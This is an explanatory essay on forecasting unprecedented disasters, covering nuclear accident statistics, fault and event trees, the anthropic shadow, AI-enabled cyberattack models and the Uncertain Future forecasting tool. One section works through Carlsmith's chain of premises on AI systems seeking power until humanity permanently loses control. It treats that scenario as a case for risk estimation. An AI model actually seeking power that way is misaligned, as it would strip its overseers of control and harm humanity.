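Engineers can work out how likely a reactor's remaining safeguards were to fail during an incident, because they can test pumps and valves many times. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* covers 1,250 events, selected for their importance to safety and their potential as precursors of accidents. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) combined a large database of precursors with generic safety models of reactors. They attribute 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, meaning causes from outside the system. They calculate that designs which deal with those factors could cut accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors.

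The method assumes that disasters begin in the same ways as near misses, which may be false for the worst disasters. A long list of pump failures, for example, would have given little warning of the Fukushima tsunami. The method also assumes that people report near misses consistently, but a country that improves its reporting can appear to become more dangerous. Rose and Sweeting found that the known accident rate in the United States was more than three times the rate elsewhere, and they could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or Americans were better at recording them.

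Analysts can't measure how often nuclear crises lead to war the way engineers can test how often a pump fails. When an officer correctly dismisses a false alarm, one analyst will conclude that his judgement prevented a war, and another that the system worked because it left the decision to a person. They can agree on every fact about the incident, yet one can put the chance of war at 30% and the other at 0.1%.

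### How large the next accident could be

Researchers estimate the chance of an accident worse than any so far by fitting a curve to the sizes of past accidents and extending it. Wheatley and colleagues found that after Three Mile Island the median cost of a nuclear accident fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the distribution of costs developed an extremely heavy tail. The tail follows a Pareto power law with an exponent α between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.5, accidents costing at least 100 times as much are only a tenth as common.

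With an exponent below 1, the average loss is mathematically infinite, because rare huge accidents add more to the average than common small ones, however far up the scale one goes. In practice, a few events account for most of the total. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the data.

Small changes in the exponent α greatly change the estimated frequency of the largest accidents. If one accident a year costs more than $20 million, the expected gap between accidents costing at least $1 trillion is ($1 trillion/$20 million)^α years. That is about 660 years for an exponent of 0.6, 220 for 0.5 and 76 for 0.4. An exponent of 0.4 is plausible. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) derives it from the share of total damage caused by the largest accident. In a 2015 preprint of *Of Disasters and Dragon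 Kings*, Wheatley and colleagues got the same value from the five costliest accidents, with a standard error of 0.19.

The results changed considerably between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The paper, published two years later, gave the same chance within 60 to 150 years, although no major accident had happened in between. In the preprint alone, the annual loss that the world should exceed only once in a century ranged from $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the accident rate and the shape of the tail.

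Any finite estimate of the average loss depends on an assumed maximum loss per accident. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the preprint puts the expected loss at about $1.5 billion a year. If the maximum is ten times higher, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a year. The correct maximum can't be determined from the data, because past losses show no sign of clustering near an upper limit.

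The largest accidents may not fit the curve for smaller ones. Didier Sornette, who co-wrote the preprint, uses the term "dragon-kings" for extreme events produced by a different process from smaller ones, such as a chain of failures that operators can no longer stop. In the preprint, radiation releases follow a power law up to a certain size, but Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 Kyshtym disaster in the Soviet Union form a separate cluster well above it. If that pattern is real, extending the curve from small accidents will underestimate the big ones.

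The evidence for the cluster is thin. The test used 15 events, four of which were the suspected dragon-kings, and gave a p-value of 0.04. The equivalent tests on financial damage gave about 0.1, which most statisticians would not count as significant. The researchers had also noticed the cluster before they chose a model to test it. Forecasters should not rely on the exact size of the effect, but those who use a single smooth curve should check how much their answer changes without it.

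### Choosing a reference class

A base rate depends on which cases are counted. Raju uses the accident record to reject manufacturers' calculations that put the risk of core damage in newer reactor designs below one in a million per reactor-year. He finds the calculations inconsistent with the record even if safety has improved exponentially over time, which addresses the objection that a French gas-cooled reactor from 1969 has little relevance to a modern one. But when he counts only reactors in India, there is too little experience to support any firm conclusion about future risk.

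Some nuclear experts argue that the risk of a particular plant is unknowable, because each reactor is unique and the industry fixes the cause of every accident, so no two accidents happen under the same conditions. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem with every client. People and companies also learn from their accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses. This is a good reply for reactors, which share much of their engineering and have thousands of reactor-years of operation behind them, but it does not help with a technology that has no losses to study.

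A forecaster can borrow a reference class from other technologies, but the result depends almost entirely on which class they choose. Suppose they choose "major new technologies", and there have been 1,000 of these, none of which wiped out humanity. After k disasters in n cases, a uniform prior gives a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next case is a disaster, so the next technology would have about a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity.

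Another option is "technologies that scientists have seriously examined as a possible cause of extinction". Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would qualify. So would particle colliders, because fears about one in Brookhaven, New York, led to a detailed technical report, according to *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005). With no extinctions in three cases, the same formula gives 1/5, or 20%, and the Jeffreys version gives 12.5%.

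The second class seems closer to a technology such as advanced AI, but its 20% comes almost entirely from the prior. The uniform prior alone would have given 50%, and three cases without a disaster are hardly any evidence. The 0.1% is based on much more data, but most of it concerns technologies like bicycles and refrigerators, which nobody expected to cause a global catastrophe. Averaging the two figures would hide this problem without solving it. A forecaster learns more by asking what a technology has in common with each class, and by treating the gap between 0.1% and 20% as a measure of how little we can learn from history. After that, the estimate has to come from a model or from judgement.

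### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate the risk of events that could have left nobody to record them. The paper mainly concerns natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose risk scientists estimate from traces on Earth.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an enormous eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity only a 10% chance of survival. Among 1,000 planets like ours, eruptions would occur on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. They would also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, 50 would have had an eruption, or 1 in 11. The true rate, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times the rate survivors would observe. This factor grows without limit as the eruptions become deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues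 conclude that the historical record provides no information about the probability of events that nobody could survive.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the argument's arithmetic but rejects its conclusion. He argues that it overlooks the evidence from people's long survival, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare. When a geologist combines this evidence with the number of eruptions in the record, the two effects cancel, and the observed frequency is a fair guide to how often eruptions occur.

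The cancellation is easy to check. Say the true chance of an eruption per period is p and the chance of surviving one is q. The probability of one particular history, with k eruptions in n periods and survivors throughout, is:

(pq)ᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = qᵏ × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The factor qᵏ does not depend on p, so it does not affect which values of p the evidence favours. Without it, the formula is the same as for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses.

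If a planet's people have lived through 11 periods and one eruption, and q, their chance of surviving an eruption, is 10%, then their survival alone favours an eruption rate of 1 in 11 per period over a rate of 1 in 2 by about 281 to 1. But among planets with survivors, finding one eruption in the record favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives overall odds of 72 to 1 in favour of 1 in 11, the frequency in the record.

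The remaining dispute is whether our own survival counts as evidence, given that we could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so she can clearly infer from its survival that eruptions are probably rare. A geologist on Earth can know everything she knows about both planets. He differs only in knowing that he is the one on Earth, and it is hard to see how that could affect the rate of eruptions. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, which he admits is controversial. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply otherwise. But these theories can have odd consequences for ordinary coin tosses that affect how many people are born, which is a reason to prefer his approach.

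The disagreement makes little difference to some estimates. Tegmark and Bostrom set an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that would destroy the Earth. They used the Earth's late formation date as evidence rather than our survival, and concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas applied the equivalent of the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and got a limit of once every 4.5 billion years, which differs from theirs by less than a factor of two.

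For most technological risks, the anthropic shadow is negligible even if Ćirković and colleagues are right. A reactor accident leaves billions of people alive to record it. A nuclear war since 1945 might have killed a large part of humanity, but probably not everyone. If the chance of such a war over the whole period was 50%, and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving it, then under their formula the true risk would be only about 6% higher, in relative terms, than the estimate from the record. Changing the prior or moving the starting date by a month affects the estimate far more.

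## Breaking an accident into steps with fault trees and event trees

An accident that has never happened may still consist of failures that happen often. Even where no reactor has melted down, pumps seize, valves stick and operators misread dials often enough for engineers to count these failures. Engineers combine the counts using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts with a single failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it.

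### Two pumps and a pipe

In an example with invented numbers, a reactor pipe breaks once in 100 years and lets the cooling water out. Either of two backup pumps can keep the core cool, and each fails one time in 1,000. If both fail, the core melts, and the building around it has a 10% chance of leaking.

The fault tree for the cooling system joins the two pump failures with an AND gate, because both have to happen. If the pumps fail independently, their probabilities multiply, giving one in a million. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough. For example, if both pumps draw on the same tank, cooling is lost if the tank is empty or both pumps fail. For independent failures A and B, the probability of at least one is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). Subtracting the last term avoids counting the case where both happen twice.

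Pumps that stand side by side rarely fail independently. They may share a power supply or a basement that floods, or the same technician may have reassembled both of them wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for it is to assume that a share β of each pump's failures also disables the other pump:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at a tenth, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. Shared causes therefore make the loss of cooling about 100 times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently. Adding a third identical pump would lower the probability to 1 in a billion if failures were independent, but with shared causes it would stay at about 1 in 10,000. A pump of a different design with its own power supply would reduce the risk more.

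The realistic figure then goes into the event tree, which starts with the broken pipe and multiplies along each branch.

| Emergency cooling | Building | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | No melt | About 1 in 100 |
| Fails | Holds | Core melts, little radioactivity escapes | 9 in 10 million |
| Fails | Leaks | Core melts, radioactivity escapes | 1 in 10 million |

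Each probability on a branch must account for the earlier events on that branch. If an earthquake broke the pipe, it may also have cracked the building, and the 10% would then be too low.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the first full-scale attempt in 1972, and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. American reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so his team had to estimate the risk instead of measuring it. They used event trees to define thousands of paths to an accident, and fault trees to work out how often each safety system would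 fail, based on data about pumps, pipes, valves and human error. They then calculated how many people would be hurt under 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

The team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, give or take a factor of five. With the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant one melt every 200 years on average, and the most likely kind of melt would kill nobody. The team put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year across all 100 reactors. In its summary, it gave the same chance for a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American town.

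Critics attacked both the calculations and the summary's confident tone, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a panel of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the error ranges "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the 1 in 20,000 estimate was too high or too low, because they had found mistakes in both directions. Rasmussen's team had made reactors look safer than they were by dealing inadequately with common-cause failures, but more dangerous by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency.

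A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated both problems. Human error started it, and it disabled several supposedly independent safety systems, partly because the builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven of the reactor's pressure relief valves. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. Readers of Rasmussen's study would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

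The study's appendix put the chance that the fire would have melted the core at 1 in 300, but Lewis and colleagues objected to its use of probability. Four of the valves had worked for five and a half hours before failing. The appendix treated that as the average time to a random failure, and so calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. They actually failed because they ran on compressed air, which ran out. The same reasoning would give a car that had just used up a full tank in 250 miles about a 14% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

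No one can prove that a tree includes every important accident. Rasmussen's team thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total. Some of Lewis's panel agreed, because several hundred reactor-years had produced no important surprise except perhaps Browns Ferry. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience alone could establish. His objection has held up best, because a tree can only include failures that someone has thought of.

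The NRC accepted the panel's findings and partially rejected its own study in 1979, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The method was dead "for two months", in the words of the NRC's later history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Then in March, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had named small coolant leaks and operator error as major sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC was neglecting these findings.

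Rasmussen's team was better at finding a reactor's weak points than at estimating how often its core would melt. Three Mile Island restored the study's reputation, but it is a weaker test of the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the study implied about a 2% chance of a melt, or 10% at the top of its range. An industry reply to the panel, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high and its error ranges 13 times too narrow. If the estimate for core melts was 12 times too high, the chance of one by 1979 would have been about 1 in 600. The worldwide rate since then, about one melt in 3,700 reactor-years on Rose and Sweeting's count, is just above the top of the study's range, although it includes reactor types that the team never examined.

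### The Space Shuttle

NASA at first used lists of possible failures to assess the Space Shuttle, without trying to calculate the chance of losing a Shuttle. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of that chance within NASA ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the high figures coming from working engineers and the low ones from managers. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000 NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

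NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. Unusually, the record is long enough to reject one of the two competing forecasts, the 1 in 100,000 figure.

NASA began using quantitative risk methods widely only after Challenger, according to Safie and Fuller, two of its engineers. Near the end of the shuttle programme, its analysts combined a detailed probabilistic model with 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at different stages. Their estimates were about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers' figure in 1986 was probably about ten times too low. At 1 in 10, NASA should have expected two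 or three losses in the first 25 flights. It lost one, on the 25th, and at that level of risk the chance of losing one or none was about 27%.

Hindsight helped the later analysts a great deal, because they knew what had destroyed both orbiters. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) reports that the risk changed in steps rather than declining smoothly as NASA gained experience, and that it could rise when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. A forecaster who fits a steady learning curve to a technology's early record would miss such increases. According to *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SPRA) Iteration 3.2*, much of the risk came from the Shuttle's basic design and the conditions of spaceflight, and NASA was unlikely to reduce that risk much before the Shuttle retired.

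### A fault tree for accidental nuclear war

Engineers cannot run repeated tests on nuclear crises as they do on pumps. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with Challenger, calls this a difference of degree, since the Shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. They could, however, examine damaged seals from earlier flights.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applies fault trees to the case where the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. One such false alarm came in 1995, when Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible missile. The model treats false alarms as random events and multiplies their rate by the probability that leaders take one for a real attack and respond. It also estimates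 the chance of a crisis between the two countries, since an alarm is more believable during one. The public evidence is thin, so the paper's supplement uses counts from 1977 to 1983 of American meetings held to assess possible attacks, and assumes that the basic systems have stayed in place since about 1975.

A crisis has the same effect here as a shared power supply has on two pumps, which some invented numbers make clear. Suppose crises take up 1% of the time. Serious false alarms occur at a rate of one a year during a crisis and one every ten years otherwise, and leaders would launch after 1 in 10 of them during a crisis but only 1 in 10,000 in calm times. The risk of war is:

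0.01 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00101 a year

This is about 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the average rate of alarms by the average chance of a launch would give 1 in 8,300, which is too low because alarms are most frequent when leaders are most likely to believe them. The 1% of the time spent in crisis accounts for 99% of the risk.

A tree like this can still help compare precautions when its total is little better than a guess. Barrett and colleagues found that two precautions reduced the risk in their model. One was moving each side's missile submarines further from the other's coast, which gives leaders more time to check an alarm. The other was lowering the level of alert for part of the time. With the invented numbers above, though, lowering the alert only in calm periods could remove at most 1% of the risk, so the timing would matter a great deal. Barrett and colleagues also warn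 that either step could affect other dangers, such as deliberate nuclear war, which their tree leaves out.

Others also see the method's main value in tracing the steps. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that this can reveal paths to nuclear war that people would otherwise overlook, but that a thorough analysis of deterrence needs much more research. RAND, a research organisation, drew simple fault trees for three paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict and found that the United States did not seem to use any method consistently to assess the risk.

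### Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a single branch of an event tree. It has six premises, and he gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true. The argument covers the period up to 2070 and concerns AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business and military strategy.

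| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
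| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His total in 2021 was therefore about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The result is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Raising each one by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives a product of 12.7%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%.

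Critics argue that chains like this tend to give answers that are too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't show that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened, and they tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%. Someone who says 80% at each of six steps when the right answer is 95% gets 26% instead of 74%. A chain also leaves out every other route to the same disaster.

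The bias can also run the other way. A detailed story often sounds more plausible than it should, and breaking it into steps shows how many things have to go as described. Critics could instead list six things that must go right for humanity to stay in control. If each had an 80% chance, the chance of safety would be 26% and the chance of disaster 74%. A forecaster who gets 5% from one chain and 74% from the other can see that the answer depends on the choice of steps.

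The choice of steps is partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own closely related but not identical claims. The more reliable benefit of a chain is that it shows where people disagree. If one person puts the overall probability at 5% and another at 50%, they can compare their estimates for each step and see whether they disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive or how hard it will be to control.

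### Estimating harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cybercrime has something that existential risk lacks, which is a history of losses. In December 2025 the AI-safety organisation SaferAI published nine models of attacks that ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected loss in each model as:

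annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into stages from a standard catalogue, such as gaining access and running malicious code, and multiplying the probabilities that each stage succeeds given that the previous one did. They first estimate all these quantities for attackers without AI, then estimate how each would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks. When a better AI system appears, forecasters can update the estimate by looking up its benchmark score instead of starting again.

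Most of the numbers still come from judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. The experts estimated the quantities in one model, on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized firms, then discussed their answers and estimated them again. A single model required 50 estimates from each expert per round, so for the other models the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

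On the ransomware model, where both groups gave answers, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such errors multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. No one knows which group was closer to the truth.

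In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss, most of all for phishing. The loss fell in the other two, which covered espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder such attackers. They also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which removes the small chance of an enormous loss and would lower the average even if the crime itself did not change.

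Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Even the estimates without AI are weak, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet too. The researchers publish the numbers anyway so that experts can identify exactly where they disagree. The nuclear precedent supports this decision. The Reactor Safety Study's most useful results came from its list of weak points, and reviewers found its errors only because they could check the calculations.

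### When the argument itself is wrong

A tree can contain a mistake that none of its branches allows for. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's correction in effect adds a fork at the start, where the argument is either sound or flawed. They assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, which raised a calculated risk of one in a billion to just over one in a million. The Reactor Safety Study gave a starting figure as low as theirs for a real technology, putting the chance of its worst accident, with 3,300 early deaths, at about one in a billion per reactor-year. After the Lewis review, 1 in 1,000 would have been too low an estimate of the chance that the study was seriously flawed.

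Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three, because they are easier to judge separately. The underlying theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactive heat. The model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. Or someone can make an arithmetic error. Hospital staff get the drug dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, and Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, but unlikely to be many thousands of times more so.

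Small chances of error add up in a long argument. One paper used an argument of about 30 steps to conclude that a particle collider at Brookhaven had a less than 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a dangerous form of matter. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in the argument would be about 0.3%.

One objection is that the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is itself a guess, and this guess largely determines the answer. The one-in-a-billion example shows this when the chance of a flaw stays at 1 in 1,000 and only the guess changes.

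| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what this figure should be for the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine near Geneva. A flaw in a safety argument usually doesn't mean that the activity is dangerous, and the Brookhaven case suggests that the figure can be low. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found that its safety argument had overlooked the anthropic shadow. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original.

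Ord and colleagues therefore work backwards and ask how low the unknown figure would have to be. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. Someone who thinks the machine is safe can then argue for that figure, which is more manageable than defending a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, because no amount of checking could make anyone that sure of an argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of probabilities that low at a conference in Oxford.

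The correction raises the estimate substantially even for a reader who doubts it. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong, and that the original one in a billion should stand, must still give 10% weight to one in a million. The average is about one in 10 million, or 100 times the original estimate.

A second safety argument, like a second pump, helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million if their flaws are independent, but about 1 in 10,000 if a tenth of the flaws are shared. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that black holes from the collider would be harmless. Two depend on theories about how tiny black holes behave, so a mistake in the physics could undermine both. The third relies much more on observation. If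 the collider could make black holes that quickly swallowed the Earth, cosmic rays would have made them in white dwarfs and neutron stars too, and astronomers can see that such stars have survived.

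## The 2009 model of Rayhawk and colleagues

A group at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a model that took a range of dates or quantities for most steps and calculated an answer for every year from 2010 to 2070. Carlsmith, more than a decade later, gave each step a single probability and calculated an answer only for 2070. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented the group's model in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain. It ran as a web application called The Uncertain Future, where people entered their own beliefs and saw graphs of what those beliefs implied. According to the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, the description that accompanies the code, the developers did most of the work in the summer of 2008. They announced the application's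 release in December 2009.

The model forecast when human-level AI would arrive. It treated nuclear war and other disasters as interruptions to the research and did not estimate the chance that AI itself would cause a catastrophe. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a run ends when it reaches human-level AI, a disaster or the year 2070. The model therefore leaves out what the AI does next, which takes up most of Carlsmith's chain. But its method for turning a very uncertain rate of disaster into a probability works for any technology.

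### The case against a single storyline

Rayhawk and colleagues complained that the best-known futurists each concentrated on one scenario. Their example was Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives dates for the development of AI but no probabilities for them. A detailed scenario, like a long chain of premises, can be unlikely even if every event in it is likely. Many users of the tool found that they had assigned less than half of their total probability to the future they had thought of as the main one.

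The problem is worse because even experts put too much confidence in scenarios they can easily picture. Extending a historical trend doesn't require a vivid scenario, but it assumes that the conditions behind the trend will last. Rayhawk and colleagues argued that policymakers who rely on either scenarios or trends neglect the broad "everything else" category, where surprises come from.

Their remedy was to ask about each part of the future separately. Users gave a distribution for how long computers would keep getting cheaper, another for how much computing power a simulated brain needs, and others for nuclear war and for advances in human intelligence. Someone who knew nothing about nuclear risk could adopt an expert's estimate for that question and still disagree with the experts about AI. Two people with different final answers could compare their inputs to find the source of the disagreement,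 as with Carlsmith's premises. Users could also compare the calculated answer with their overall impression. The Uncertain Future points out that if the two differ wildly, at least one must be wrong, and that it may be the calculated answer, because the impression may draw on information that none of the separate questions asked for.

The tool listed published claims beside each question, many of them with a button that loaded a probability distribution showing how the designers interpreted the claim. The interpretations below are for human-level AI that does not copy the brain. The probabilities by 2070 follow from the median and spread that the designers chose.

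| Thinker | Median year | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 2040 | 99% |
| Nick Bostrom | 2050 | 65% |
| Jeff Hawkins | 2050 | 79% |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 2098 | 18% |
| John McCarthy | 2150 | 13% |

The designers shaped these distributions as much as the thinkers did. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had said only that it might take five years or 500, and that he doubted it would take that long. Relying on experts also does little to prevent errors on this subject. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* examines 95 predictions that researchers at the same institute had collected, and finds the experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

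### The Bayes net behind the tool

Rayhawk and colleagues described their model as a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which an arrow from one to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The modeller only has to specify probabilities for each quantity given the states of the quantities that point to it. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations, so describing them without this structure takes 1,023 probabilities. With it, 40 are enough if each event depends directly on at most two others.

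In the continuous-time version, events can happen at any moment, and the modeller gives each event a rate instead of a probability. AI might arrive at a rate of 5% a year in peacetime and 0% a year after a nuclear war. The arrow from war to AI represents this effect. Rayhawk and colleagues preferred this approach to two older methods: trend impact analysis, in which forecasters adjust a projected trend for events that might disturb it, and cross impact analysis, in which they adjust the probability of each event according to whether other events happen. They thought a Bayes net was easier to extend, because a modeller can add or replace one part without rebuilding the rest. They also hoped to add decisions, so that a government could compare policies within the same model.

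The tool makes little use of these methods. Most of its uncertain quantities keep the first value they take, and most of the remaining arithmetic multiplies or combines independent probabilities, so a reader can follow the whole calculation by hand.

### From separate beliefs to a date for AI

The tool distinguishes AI that copies the structure of the human brain from AI that programmers design using a theory of intelligence. *A5 Math*, one of the pages that document the calculations, gives the formula for the first kind in any given year:

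P(brain-like AI) = P(possible in principle) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough neuroscience)

The first factor stays the same in every year, so a user who sets it at 90% can never get more than a 90% chance of brain-like AI. The other two factors rise over time.

For neuroscience, users choose a median date and a spread, and the tool fits a lognormal distribution to the number of years after 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. A lognormal distribution suits a quantity that results from multiplying many independent factors, and it gives very late dates more probability than a normal distribution does. It also gives some probability to dates that have already passed, so a forecaster has to remove that part of the curve and scale up the rest. In the table's reading of Bostrom, for instance, about 13% of the probability falls before 2010.

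The hardware is sufficient if the best-funded project can buy enough computing power to run a simulated brain:

computing power per dollar × budget ≥ computing power needed

Dividing both sides by the budget gives a threshold for how much computing power a dollar must buy. If the budget and the power needed are both lognormal, the threshold is lognormal too, because dividing two quantities subtracts their logarithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, give or take two orders of magnitude (one standard deviation), and that the budget is $100 million, give or take half an order of magnitude. The median threshold is then 10⁹ operations per second per dollar, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 0.5²), or 2.06 orders of magnitude. If a dollar buys 10⁸, one order of magnitude below the median, the chance that it is enough is 31%. Fixing the budget at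 exactly $100 million would hardly change this figure, because almost all the uncertainty is about the brain.

The model has a separate distribution for computing power per dollar, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off towards a limit. The limit depends on when the user expects Moore's law to end. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, two users who disagree by ten years about that date will get limits that differ by a factor of 32.

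Users enter a single distribution for AI that doesn't copy the brain, without splitting it into steps. *A6 Math* then combines the two kinds, subtracting the overlap so that futures with both don't count twice:

P(either) = P(brain-like) + P(other) − P(brain-like) × P(other)

The product in the last term is correct only if the two kinds are independent. They can't be entirely independent, because neither will ever exist if human-level AI is impossible in principle.

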